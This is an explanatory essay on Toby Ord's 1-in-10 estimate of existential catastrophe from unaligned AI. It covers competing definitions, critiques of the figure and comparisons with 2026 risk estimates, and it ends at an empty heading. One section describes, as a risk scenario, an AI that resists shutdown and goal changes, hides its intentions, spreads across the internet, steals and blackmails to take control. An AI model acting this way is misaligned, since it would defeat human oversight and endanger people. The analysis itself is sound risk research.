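# Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of existential risk from AI, and what "existential catastrophe" covers

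## What "existential catastrophe" means

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's entire future, the Oxford moral philosopher Toby Ord estimated about a 1-in-10 chance that unaligned artificial intelligence (roughly, AI whose goals do not match human values) will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. An existential catastrophe in Ord's sense can leave billions of people alive, and some ways the human species could end would not qualify. His estimate is therefore different from a 1-in-10 chance that AI kills everyone, though readers can easily confuse the two.

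### Bostrom's definition and Ord's

The concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. He classed a stolen car as personal and endurable, and a genocide as local and terminal. He used "existential" only for risks that were both global and terminal, those that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A terminal outcome did not have to be fatal. Bostrom's examples for a single person included a lifetime prison sentence, because the prisoner survives but loses most of the life he might have had.

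Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom reworded the definition to cover any risk that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". The word "premature" matters because the laws of physics presumably make extinction inevitable eventually. If humanity lasts until the heat death of the universe and has by then realised a good part of its potential, Bostrom counts that as a success. The word "desirable" means that a rich and technologically advanced future could still be a failure.

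Ord's definition is much shorter. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. He kept the focus on potential, and his discussion makes clear that the loss must be permanent. He dropped the separate mention of extinction, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), a survey of possible definitions, Hilary Greaves judges his and Bostrom's essentially equivalent.

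Ord counts a catastrophe as existential even when the loss of humanity's potential is only nearly complete, with some minor kinds of flourishing surviving or a remote chance of recovery remaining. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, collects the passages where he discusses this. He deliberately leaves the threshold vague, saying only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". He also chose not to specify how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential, which causes problems later.

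### The three forms

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by which outcome becomes permanent: human extinction, the loss of civilisation, or a civilisation that is intact but terrible.

Extinction is the easiest kind of existential catastrophe to understand. In one of Bostrom's early examples, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

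In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but civilisation never comes back. Greaves describes a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, with advanced technology never re-emerging. Bostrom thought that survivors would probably rebuild eventually, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why they wouldn't. One possible reason is that earlier generations have already used up the coal, oil and ores that a primitive society could reach.

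An unrecoverable dystopia is a lasting civilisation with little value and no way out. Ord divides these by how many of the inhabitants want the world they live in, and the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement that Ord helped to start, has an entry setting out the division:

- In an *enforced* dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
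- In an *undesired* dystopia, nobody wants it. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All of them hate the arrangement, and fear of the others keeps each of them obeying.
- In a *desired* dystopia, most people are content. Ord's examples include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion and one where humans deliberately replace themselves with machines incapable of feeling, not realising how much less valuable those machines are.

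An AI catastrophe could take more than one of the three forms. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists superintelligence with faulty goals twice, once among the sudden extinctions and again among what he called "shrieks", futures in which an advanced civilisation realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. A single probability for AI therefore combines deadly and survivable outcomes, and Ord never estimated them separately.

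### What the definition leaves out, and what it lets in

A disaster can kill billions of people without being an existential catastrophe. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and the survivors of the lesser war could still have most of human history ahead of them. In Ord's terms, the 99 per cent war is an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never recover. Bostrom likewise called a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade extremely horrible but classed it as endurable for humanity as a whole. Ord excludes "new dark ages" for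 the same reason, and he has said that Covid-19 was not an existential risk.

The definition also covers events that hardly look like catastrophes. Ord writes that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present condition, then merely locking in that condition would count, for instance through an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. Nobody suffers at the time, but the child may have lost most of what life could have offered.

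Ord's hundred-year window applies to the point of no return, even if the harm comes much later. A loss of control in 2090 that led to the last human death in 2300 would therefore count.

### Why the concept depends on values

In his later paper, Bostrom concedes that the concept is partly evaluative. Observers could in principle establish from the facts alone that humanity had died out or had permanently stagnated below the technological ceiling. But to say that an advanced civilisation had squandered its potential, they would also need a view of what it should have done with that potential.

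Reasonable people could disagree widely about which futures count as existential catastrophes. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom considered the possibility that a desirable future has to include the people alive today, as many of them would like. In that case, even a smooth transition to a far better world would be an existential disaster if it took eighty years, because nearly everyone now living would miss it. Bostrom left the question open. In an example from the EA Forum entry, a world that permanently gave everyone the life of the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries might count as a dystopia for a classical utilitarian, who would compare it with worlds optimised for positive experience. Someone concerned chiefly with suffering might see nothing catastrophic in a future of unconscious machines.

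The same problem applies to extinction. Greaves points out that the badness of extinction follows naturally from totalism, the view that a world's value is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Whether extinction is bad is less clear on views that tie value to how things go for particular people, and some writers think human extinction would be a net gain because of what humans do to other animals. Bostrom avoids the dispute by defining every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, whether or not it is bad on balance.

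### Three hard cases

Suppose AI systems take permanent control of the world. Nobody dies in the takeover and everyone is healthy and rich, but no human ever again decides anything important. If the AI systems hold the world at roughly its present level, with better medicine, this looks like Ord's locked-in status quo and so like an existential catastrophe. If they let people flourish on a vast scale, whether it is a catastrophe depends on how much human control matters to a good future. Someone who measures potential purely in welfare may think little has been lost. Greaves goes further, writing in a footnote that even a takeover by AI that feels nothing, combined with human extinction, need not be an existential catastrophe if that AI went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. An AI takeover is therefore not an existential catastrophe by definition. That conclusion needs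 a further premise about what the AI would do and what is worth having, though the premise may well be safe to assume.

In the LessWrong post *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, Vladimir_Nesov (2025) describes a future in which humanity keeps the Solar System but permanently loses its claim to a significant share of the roughly 4 billion galaxies it could otherwise reach. Many people would not call that doom, but Nesov places it solidly within Bostrom's definition. He concludes that someone could consistently put "p(doom)", the informal shorthand for the chance of an AI disaster, at 20 per cent and existential risk at 90 to 98 per cent.

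Bostrom's own figures show why confinement to Earth could count as an existential catastrophe. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, while his lower bound for biological humans spread across the accessible universe is 10³⁴ years. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, a humanity confined to Earth gets one part in ten quadrillion of what it might have had, and the fraction would still be tiny if it settled the rest of the Solar System. Many people reject the premise that value grows this way. They may think that a billion years of peace and discovery around one star achieves most of what matters, in which case confinement would be no catastrophe at all. Another objection is that an "existential" war is normally one that could destroy a country, not one that merely limits its expansion. This objection has some merit, but it bears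 more on Bostrom's choice of name than on whether the loss would be real.

The remaining case is human extinction followed by worthy successors. Ord's "humanity" is broader than *Homo sapiens*. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, he says the term should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Bostrom also saw no reason to limit what matters to one biological species, and he thought that permanently ruling out any transformation beyond our species might itself be an existential catastrophe. If every human died but worthy successors flourished, neither Ord nor Bostrom would have to call it an existential catastrophe, though an estimate of the chance that every human dies would still include it. Existential catastrophe is therefore mostly a wider category than human extinction, but it does not include every case of extinction.

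Much then depends on what counts as "worthy", as Ord's example of unfeeling machines shows. Descent also matters, because on his wording an intelligent species that happened to evolve on an empty Earth millions of years later would not preserve humanity's potential.

### Greaves's alternative

Greaves tries to repair the vague part of all this, the word "potential". She considers three readings.

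Potential might mean the value of the best future still possible. She objects to this definition with the example of a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out, but has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. Because the best future is still possible, the definition implies that almost nothing has been lost, which seems plainly wrong.

Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best available course, an idea Ord considers in an endnote. Greaves objects that many of the feared scenarios are frightening because nobody expects humanity to act that well. Assuming the best conduct rules out the lasting dictatorship, for example.

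That leaves expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Greaves thinks that a sensible reading of "potential" comes to the same thing, and that it is less confusing to use expected value openly. Her preferred definition is an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". Leaving permanence aside, the condition for an event C is

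E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

where V is the value of the future, E(V) its expected value on present evidence, and E_C(V) its expected value if C were to happen. X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, which serves as the yardstick. The fraction α is a matter of choice; Greaves suggests 90 per cent and would accept 50.

In the dictatorship example, suppose extinction and life under the regime both score 0, and the free future that people had expected scores 100. After the takeover, the chance of that future is 1 per cent, so the expected value is 1. Humanity has lost 99 of its 100 points, and the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe on any reasonable α, even though the best possible future still scores 100.

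Suppose the dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent and the public finds out years later. Everyone's expectations collapse at that point, but the catastrophe surely happened at the takeover. Greaves therefore refines the definition by calculating E_C(V) from what C would bring about, leaving out what C would merely reveal.

Greaves's definition is clearer than Ord's, but it still depends on values, since someone has to supply V. It also measures loss against the future humanity can presently expect rather than the best future it could have, and the two may differ greatly in value. In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill argued that humanity could avoid every outcome people would ordinarily call a catastrophe and still miss most of the value it could achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding an early catastrophe, and that the future it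 then gets is worth 10 per cent of a really good one. Removing the early danger altogether would raise the expected value from 8 per cent to 10 per cent, while making the surviving futures as good as they could be would raise it to 80 per cent. Drifting permanently into such a mediocre world would count as an existential catastrophe when measured against the best possible future, but not on Greaves's definition, because people's expectations had already accounted for it.

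## How Ord reached one in ten, and what the figure includes

Ord's estimate comes from a summary table in chapter six of *The Precipice*, which gives his best guess at the chance that each major threat will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
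| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Natural threats barely affect the total. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from a supervolcanic eruption at 1 in 10,000 and from an asteroid or comet at 1 in a million.

Ord's total of 1 in 6 roughly follows from the individual estimates. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of escaping all of them is 0.9 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50 × 0.999³, or about 82 per cent. That leaves an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than his total. Unaligned AI accounts for over half of that risk.

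Ord had arrived at the AI figure before the book came out. In a conversation with William MacAskill, published as EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)*, he gave estimates of about 10 per cent for AI, 5 per cent for biological risks and 1 in 6 overall, and called the numbers "all very rough". By 2020 he had lowered his estimate for engineered pandemics to 1 in 30 but had not changed the one for AI.

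### The two steps

In the book, Ord starts from what he takes to be the overall view of AI experts, that there is about a 1-in-2 chance that AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive within the century. His final figure of 1 in 10 then implies a 1-in-5 chance of existential catastrophe if they arrive.

He confirmed this reading in a podcast interview, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *#72*, released by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in the week of the book's publication. He put the chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50 per cent, and the chance of then coming through the transition still in charge of our future at only 80 per cent:

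0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Ord had more support for the 50 per cent figure, because he could cite surveys of both AI researchers and the public. He based the 20 per cent mainly on the difficulty specialists were having in aligning AI with human values, and said they were "not that hopeful about it".

He also thought that uncertainty ruled out a very low number. He saw no reason to start out nearly certain that humans would keep control once they were no longer the most intelligent beings, and suggested that the chance of losing control was somewhere between 5 and 95 per cent. Combined with a 50 per cent chance of AGI, that range puts the overall risk between 2.5 and 47.5 per cent. Ord described his estimate as the average of a broad range of possible values. Someone who thought the true risk equally likely to be 1 per cent or 19 per cent would also report 10 per cent.

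Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, objected to the second step, arguing that if the danger is so obvious, surely nobody would finish building the system or turn it on. Ord replied that the evidence would probably stay ambiguous. Some developers would put the risk at 50 per cent and others at 2 per cent, and those who thought it small would go ahead under economic or military pressure.

### The argument for a takeover

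Ord begins by arguing that humans control the planet because of their mental abilities, and that the future of chimpanzees now depends largely on human choices. If people build AI that surpasses them in almost every domain, they should expect to lose that control unless they have a very good plan for keeping it.

He then considers how such a system might get its goals. A leading approach in 2020 combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some results and penalising others. Designers can specify the rewards, or the system can infer them by watching people. Ord doubts that either method could capture human values, which are complicated, change over time and differ from person to person. The resulting flawed copy may be harmless while the system is weak, but the missing parts matter more as the system's power to change the world grows.

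A system that seeks high reward also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then collect less reward. For similar reasons, it would resist changes to its goals and try to gain money, computing power and human help. People would try to stop this, so the system would have an incentive to hide its intentions until it could take control.

Ord agrees with sceptics that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would realise that nobody wanted it to. He still sees a risk because researchers don't know how to build a system that, when its goals conflict with what people want, changes those goals instead of working around the people who object. In a passage that also appears in Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, he describes the few researchers working on ways to keep control as "the leading voices of concern".

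An AI system would not need robots to take over. It could copy itself across the internet, hijack millions of computers, steal money, and pay or blackmail people to act for it. Human criminals have already done each of these things. Ord admits that the next stage, from something like a criminal network to world power, is more speculative. The system might improve its own intelligence, invent new weapons or manipulate political leaders.

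This argument makes a takeover plausible, but it does not produce the 1 in 5 figure. Ord acknowledged this, telling Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to keep his subjective estimates separate from the science, and that readers need not feel "compelled to these numbers" by the chapters on each risk. He gave numbers because words such as "serious" could mean almost anything. *A Critique of The Precipice*, the result of a seven-week exercise in finding weaknesses in the book, objects that specialists' intuitions are often unreliable and that nobody can check forecasts about unprecedented events a century away. These objections are a good reason to distrust any precise figure, including a very low one.

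### How precise the figure is, and what it assumes

Ord says the table's estimates are meant to show the right order of magnitude, and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that means about 3 to 30 per cent.

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), Michael Aird found this surprisingly confident. He thought that even after years of research, people might still be unsure of the order of magnitude. Ord's other remarks suggest that he did not treat the range as a strict limit. In the interview he called an estimate of 2 per cent "not all that different" from his own, and in the book he said much the same about 1 per cent.

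Ord reasons that it takes little evidence to move between probabilities such as 10 per cent and 1 per cent. The odds of catastrophe are 1 to 9 at 10 per cent and 1 to 99 at 1 per cent. Evidence eleven times more likely in a world where AI turns out safe than in one where it leads to catastrophe would move someone from the higher figure to the lower. Ord adds that either probability would make AI a global priority.

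Ord's estimates also assume that near misses and clearer signs of danger will prompt serious efforts to reduce the risks, especially from AI and engineered pandemics. If the world mostly ignored the risks, he would put the total at about 1 in 3. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets, one of which people will probably remove in time. Ord's comparison concerns the total risk, but if the risk from AI alone also doubled without a stronger response, it would be 1 in 5.

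The allowance makes the estimate harder to test. If safety work succeeds and the century ends without disaster, that would fit both Ord's view and the view that there was never much danger.

### Which outcomes count

Ord writes that an AI takeover "needn't involve the extinction of humanity". In the interview he said, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk." He doubted that even an AI that had gone badly wrong would want to kill everyone, since humans might be the most interesting thing it had access to. But if people survived only as something for the AI to study or use, they would have lost most of their potential.

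Even Ord's interviewers blurred the distinction between existential catastrophe and extinction. Robert Wiblin introduced the table as a list of the chances of human extinction, and the episode's web page advertised a discussion of "Toby's estimate of unaligned AI causing human extinction in the next century".

The 10 per cent also differs somewhat from the chance of an AI takeover, because Ord allows that, with luck, a takeover could leave humanity with a good or decent future. If, for example, a quarter of takeovers turned out well enough not to count as existential catastrophes, a 1-in-5 chance of catastrophe after AGI would require about a 27 per cent chance of takeover. In the interview Ord sometimes treated losing control and losing humanity's potential as the same thing, so it is unclear how far his estimate allows for good takeovers.

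### Which causes count

The book never says exactly what "unaligned AI" includes. Aird lists five kinds of danger that Ord might have had in mind:

- AI systems that pursue goals their operators never intended.
- AI systems that try to do what their operators want but make a catastrophic mistake.
- AI systems that faithfully serve one person or group, such as a dictator, against everyone else.
- AI systems that follow the values humanity thinks it has, when those values are mistaken or people would reject them on reflection.
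- AI systems with no goals of their own that make other dangers worse, for example by destabilising nuclear deterrence. People often call these structural risks.

Ord concentrates on AI systems seizing control, which he considers the most plausible route to existential catastrophe. He also mentions deliberate misuse and people gradually handing over more power to AI. Aird could not tell whether the 10 per cent covered these too. Ord might have left them out because he thought them negligible, but his table includes a risk as small as 1 in a billion, for an exploding star. Or he might have thought them important but not estimated them, in which case the total risk from AI would be greater than 1 in 10.

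Ord describes the 1 in 6 as his best guess at the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact, so that total should include every AI danger he took seriously. He would presumably have counted a plague designed with AI under engineered pandemics, and a nuclear war that AI helped to start under nuclear war.

It is harder to tell whether Ord counts an AI-backed dictatorship under AI or under "other anthropogenic risks", a group that includes dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. He gives that whole group 1 in 50, so moving all of it into the AI row would raise the AI figure only to about 12 per cent.

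The two-step calculation suggests a narrower reading of the estimate. Its second step is about humanity losing control of its future to something more intelligent, which describes a sudden takeover and a slow handover equally well. A dictator with obedient AI fits less well, because a human would still be in charge.

### Two lower estimates

James Fodor, who reviewed the book in 2020, put the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. He accepted Ord's 50 per cent chance of AGI this century, then gave a 10 per cent chance to each of three further steps: that the AI gains the power to dominate humanity, that it has a reason to do so, and that it either wipes humanity out or keeps control permanently.

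Fodor argued that intelligence is a poor guide to power. Hitler and Stalin were not the greatest minds of their generation, and they rose by taking over existing institutions and winning people's loyalty, which an AI without a body might find difficult. He also thought that Ord had assumed an AI that relentlessly maximises a reward. People often settle for what is good enough, and AI might do the same. An AI able to make its own decisions could also change its goals, so its rule might not last.

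The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied with his own numbers for the same steps. He got about 1 per cent when he imagined a single AI system taking over, and about 8 per cent when he allowed for many systems acting together, which he thought more realistic.

| Step | Fodor | Shah, many systems |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives this century | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| AI is both able and motivated to take over | 0.01 | 0.1 |
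| The result is extinction or lasting loss of control | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Overall | 0.0005 | 0.08 |

Fodor's last step is the hardest to defend. By that point the AI has the power to dominate humanity and a reason to use it. Its goals might later change in a way that led it to give power back, but Shah put the chance of that below 1 per cent. Using Shah's estimate for this step alone raises Fodor's result tenfold, to about 0.5 per cent. Fodor's doubts about the reward-maximising machine are more persuasive, because much of Ord's argument about shutdown and resources depends on it.

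In 2020, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put the risk from AI at 0.1 to 1 per cent. He said this was the only one of Ord's estimates he meaningfully disagreed with. One reader suggested a rule of thumb of about 10 per cent for people who find the classic takeover arguments convincing, and about 1 per cent for people who don't but still expect AI to become very powerful. Garfinkel thought this was reasonable, but noted that someone fully convinced by those arguments might go well above 10 per cent. He believed Ord had already weighed up different views to reach his figure. He also thought his own range was high enough to justify a lot of work on the problem.

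### The optimizer's curse

A more recent criticism of such estimates is based on the optimizer's curse. When someone makes many uncertain estimates and picks the highest, that one is likely to be an overestimate. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) gives the example of a researcher who mistakenly puts a threat with a true probability of 0.25 per cent at 2 per cent. That threat then outranks one with a true probability of 1 per cent that the researcher judged almost correctly.

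To see how large the effect could be, titotal simulated a researcher ranking 100 threats. The true probabilities followed a power law. In the main version, a threat ten times as dangerous was ten times as rare, and no threat had a probability below 1 in 10 million. The researcher's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of up to 100 in either direction. In the median run, the researcher overestimated the top-ranked threat by a factor of about 60,000. With only 10 threats, the factor was still about 1,000.

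Dividing Ord's 10 per cent by 50,000 would give AI a 1-in-500,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, far below his figure for supervolcanoes. But the result depends heavily on the assumed size of the errors. Under titotal's assumptions, Bayes' theorem gives a simple correction for a single estimate:

corrected estimate = original estimate ÷ 10^(2.3 × (α − 1) × σ²)

Here σ is the typical error in powers of ten, and α describes how quickly dangerous threats become rare. The main simulation uses α = 2 and σ = 2. The formula stops working when the answer is near the 1-in-10-million floor, and the bottom row of this table allows for that.

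| Typical error | Ord's 10% becomes, if α = 2 | If α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of about 3 | 3% | 5% |
| Factor of 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.7% |
| Factor of 100 | About 1 in 2 million | About 1 in 100,000 |

If Ord's estimate is as accurate as he thinks, the correction is modest and leaves it around the lower end of his range. If it could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, the corrected figure depends almost entirely on the assumed pattern of threats. titotal bases the larger error on surveys in which forecasters' estimates of existential risks differed by many orders of magnitude. Some of those forecasters must be badly wrong, but their disagreement does not show how wrong Ord is.

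The power law is also open to question, as titotal acknowledges. Earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks each roughly follow one, but each is a single kind of event. There is much less reason to expect a power law to hold across threats as different as asteroids and AI. The main version also starts from the very sceptical assumption that, before any evidence is considered, each threat has only a one-in-a-million chance of being as dangerous as Ord believes AI to be.

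Ord had rejected that kind of starting point in his 2020 interview. He thought that starting with a tiny probability and demanding proof might be useful in scientific debate, but not for forming a realistic belief. Koehler pointed out that without some rule like that, people would have to worry about everything they did not understand. Ord agreed that uncertainty alone was not enough reason to worry. He thought there was a further reason in the case of AI, which was that greater intelligence had given humans control over the future of all other species.

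## Comparing one in ten with estimates of human extinction

If each possible future counts only once, Ord's one in ten is the sum of three chances:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(extinction) + P(unrecoverable collapse) + P(unrecoverable dystopia)

Ord gave only a total for all existential catastrophes from AI. His estimate for extinction can't be higher than 10 per cent (leaving aside the odd case of extinction followed by worthy successors), but it could be much lower.

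| Extinction's share of the total | If the total is 10%, extinction is | If extinction is 10%, the total is |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 50% |
| 50% | 5% | 20% |
| 90% | 9% | 11% |

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 per cent, and thinks extinction makes up half of the existential risk from AI. Her estimate of existential risk, as Ord defines it, is then 20 per cent. That is twice his estimate, even though a newspaper would report her extinction figure and his existential risk figure as "10 per cent". If she thinks extinction makes up only a fifth of the risk, her estimate is 50 per cent, five times his.

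### A century or a decade

Ord's estimate covers a hundred years, while many recent ones cover ten or fewer. The obvious way to convert between them is to assume that the risk is the same every year. In a database of published estimates, Aird (2020) did this for Ord's estimate of total existential risk, 1 in 6, and got 0.19 per cent a year. On the same assumption, 10 per cent in a century is about 1 per cent in a decade, and 10 per cent in a decade is about 65 per cent in a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

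This works well for asteroids, which are about as likely to hit the Earth in one decade as in the next, but badly for AI if most of the danger comes when AGI arrives. Someone might see a 50 per cent chance of AGI within ten years and a 90 per cent chance within a century, and think it would cause a catastrophe one time in five. She would then put the risk at 10 per cent for the decade but only 18 per cent for the century, because she thinks most of the danger is over once humanity has come through the transition safely.

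Forecasters' answers don't follow a constant rate either. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts about a disaster in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance at 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly. Extending the 2030 figure at a constant rate would give about 15 per cent by 2100, rather than 10. If progress is slow, the three figures are 0.08, 1 and 2 per cent, and the same method gives about 1.3 per cent by 2100, rather than 2.

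The 10 per cent figure for 2100 also resembles Ord's estimate, but it is for a different event, from which humanity could recover.

### How people mix them up

According to the 80,000 Hours page for Ord's 2020 interview, he gives humanity's long-term future "a 1 in 6 chance of being extinguished this century". This wording fits Ord's definition because it refers to the future being extinguished, but many readers will take it to mean the species. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Koehler described Ord's figures for natural and engineered pandemics as chances of "causing extinction". Ord explained why the figure for engineered pandemics was so much larger, but did not correct the word "extinction".

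Some writers deliberately use the vocabulary differently. At the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he will use "x-risk", the usual abbreviation of "existential risk", to mean extinction caused by AI. He is clear and consistent about this, but any "x-risk" figure from his essay would not be directly comparable with Ord's estimate, which also covers existential catastrophes other than extinction.

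Lists of p(doom) figures add to the confusion between extinction and existential catastrophe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces one such list as estimates of human extinction, though a footnote defines p(doom) by "existentially catastrophic outcomes". The list includes 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who was estimating the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", whether because of the AI itself or the people using it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* warns that some people use "doom" for extinction and others for collapse or loss of control, but then lists several figures without specifying which meaning applies to each.

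Phrases that cover both extinction and other outcomes can also be misread. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, took his title from the AI researcher Samuel Marks and asked what could be as bad as extinction. Ord's answer is a permanent collapse or a permanent dystopia. A reader who doesn't share his concern for the long-term future may not be able to think of anything as bad, and will then take the phrase to mean "extinction".

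### What people said in 2026

Many AI researchers gave estimates in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. The table lists some of that year's statements alongside Ord's.

| Who | What would happen | When | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Within 100 years | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills every human | Within 10 years | Over 10% |
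| Geoffrey Irving | "We all die" | No date | About 50% |
| Paul Christiano | "Dead or enslaved", or harmed by collateral damage | Within 1 year | Maybe 20% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover, if developers go as fast as they can | No date | About 50% |
| Buck Shlegeris | AI takeover | Within 10 years | About 35% |

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is far more pessimistic than Ord, although their estimates sound similar. Hubinger's figure counts only outcomes with no survivors, and it covers a decade, while Ord's covers a century. It also counts only deaths that happen within the decade, whereas Ord's only requires humanity to pass the point of no return within the century. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that Hubinger's warning reached the BBC, CBS and the Guardian.

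Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave no date for the deaths. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Irving also gave no time horizon in an interview where he cited the same figure. But Irving's own essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), says that what people do over the next two to ten years will settle the matter. In Ord's terms, Irving's view amounts to at least a 50 per cent chance of existential catastrophe within about a decade. Irving adds that he is not claiming precision.

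Figures from Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, are harder to compare with Ord's. He gives a 20 per cent chance that problems with misaligned AI stop "you" from living normally within a year. That includes people who die in a disaster from which the rest of humanity recovers, which Ord would not count. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, opens with a coin toss over a takeover in "the next year or so". But in the remarks Wilkins quotes, the coin flip is about building AI as quickly and easily as possible, and the one-year limit applies to the 20 per cent figure.

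Two months earlier, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano on a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". That would probably be an existential catastrophe, but it would not necessarily kill everyone.

Estimates also depend on what people assume others will do. Klainerman cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Ord's 10 per cent assumes that humanity will respond seriously to the danger, so the two figures would not be directly comparable even if they covered the same event and the same period.

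### Takeover without extinction

Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates AI takeover from human extinction. When someone asked him for the chance of human extinction in the next ten years, he gave about 35 per cent for an AI takeover. He referred to his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of what would happen to people afterwards, which he mostly agreed with.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would lead to human extinction about 25 per cent of the time and would kill about half of the people alive, on average. Combining these with Shlegeris's 35 per cent gives

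- a 35 per cent chance of takeover,
- an 18 per cent chance that a typical person dies as a result,
- a 9 per cent chance that the takeover leads to extinction.

The estimate for extinction alone is very close to Ord's 10 per cent. Under Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, the figure might be nearly four times as high, depending on how many AI takeovers would leave humanity with a good future. That higher figure covers only takeovers in the next ten years.

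Greenblatt assumes that an AI with complete power and no reason to spare humans would kill them, probably as a side effect of its industrial expansion. But he thinks sparing them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough for the AI to spare them. It might have picked up such a preference in training, or it might expect aliens who care about humans to reward it.

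He puts the chance of at least a slight motive of this kind at about 85 per cent. Such a motive might still fail to save anyone, for example if several AI systems were racing each other and none could risk the delay. Allowing for this and for possible stronger motives, he estimates a 15 per cent chance of extinction through industrial expansion. Adding the risks of killing during the takeover itself and of AI that actively aims to kill people brings his total to about 25 per cent.

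These are rough guesses, which Greenblatt calls "low-effort notes". One reader accepted the general argument but gave at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that AI would care even slightly. On that view, a takeover would usually result in extinction. If extinction made up the same share of Ord's 10 per cent as it does of Greenblatt's takeovers, it would account for about 2.5 percentage points. With the reader's numbers, it would account for closer to 9.

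Even "extinction" needs a definition. Greenblatt counts it as extinction if the last person dies within 300 years of the takeover. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires them into someone very different without their consent, but not if they choose to continue as digital copies.

In the earlier *AI Reference Classes* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected sets of past events that might resemble a takeover by AGI and used them to set starting probabilities. He estimated that the expected degree of AGI control over the world was far higher than the chance of human extinction, and he placed existential risk somewhere between the two. He described the exercise as rough and non-academic, but his ordering agrees with Greenblatt's.

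### How much the question matters

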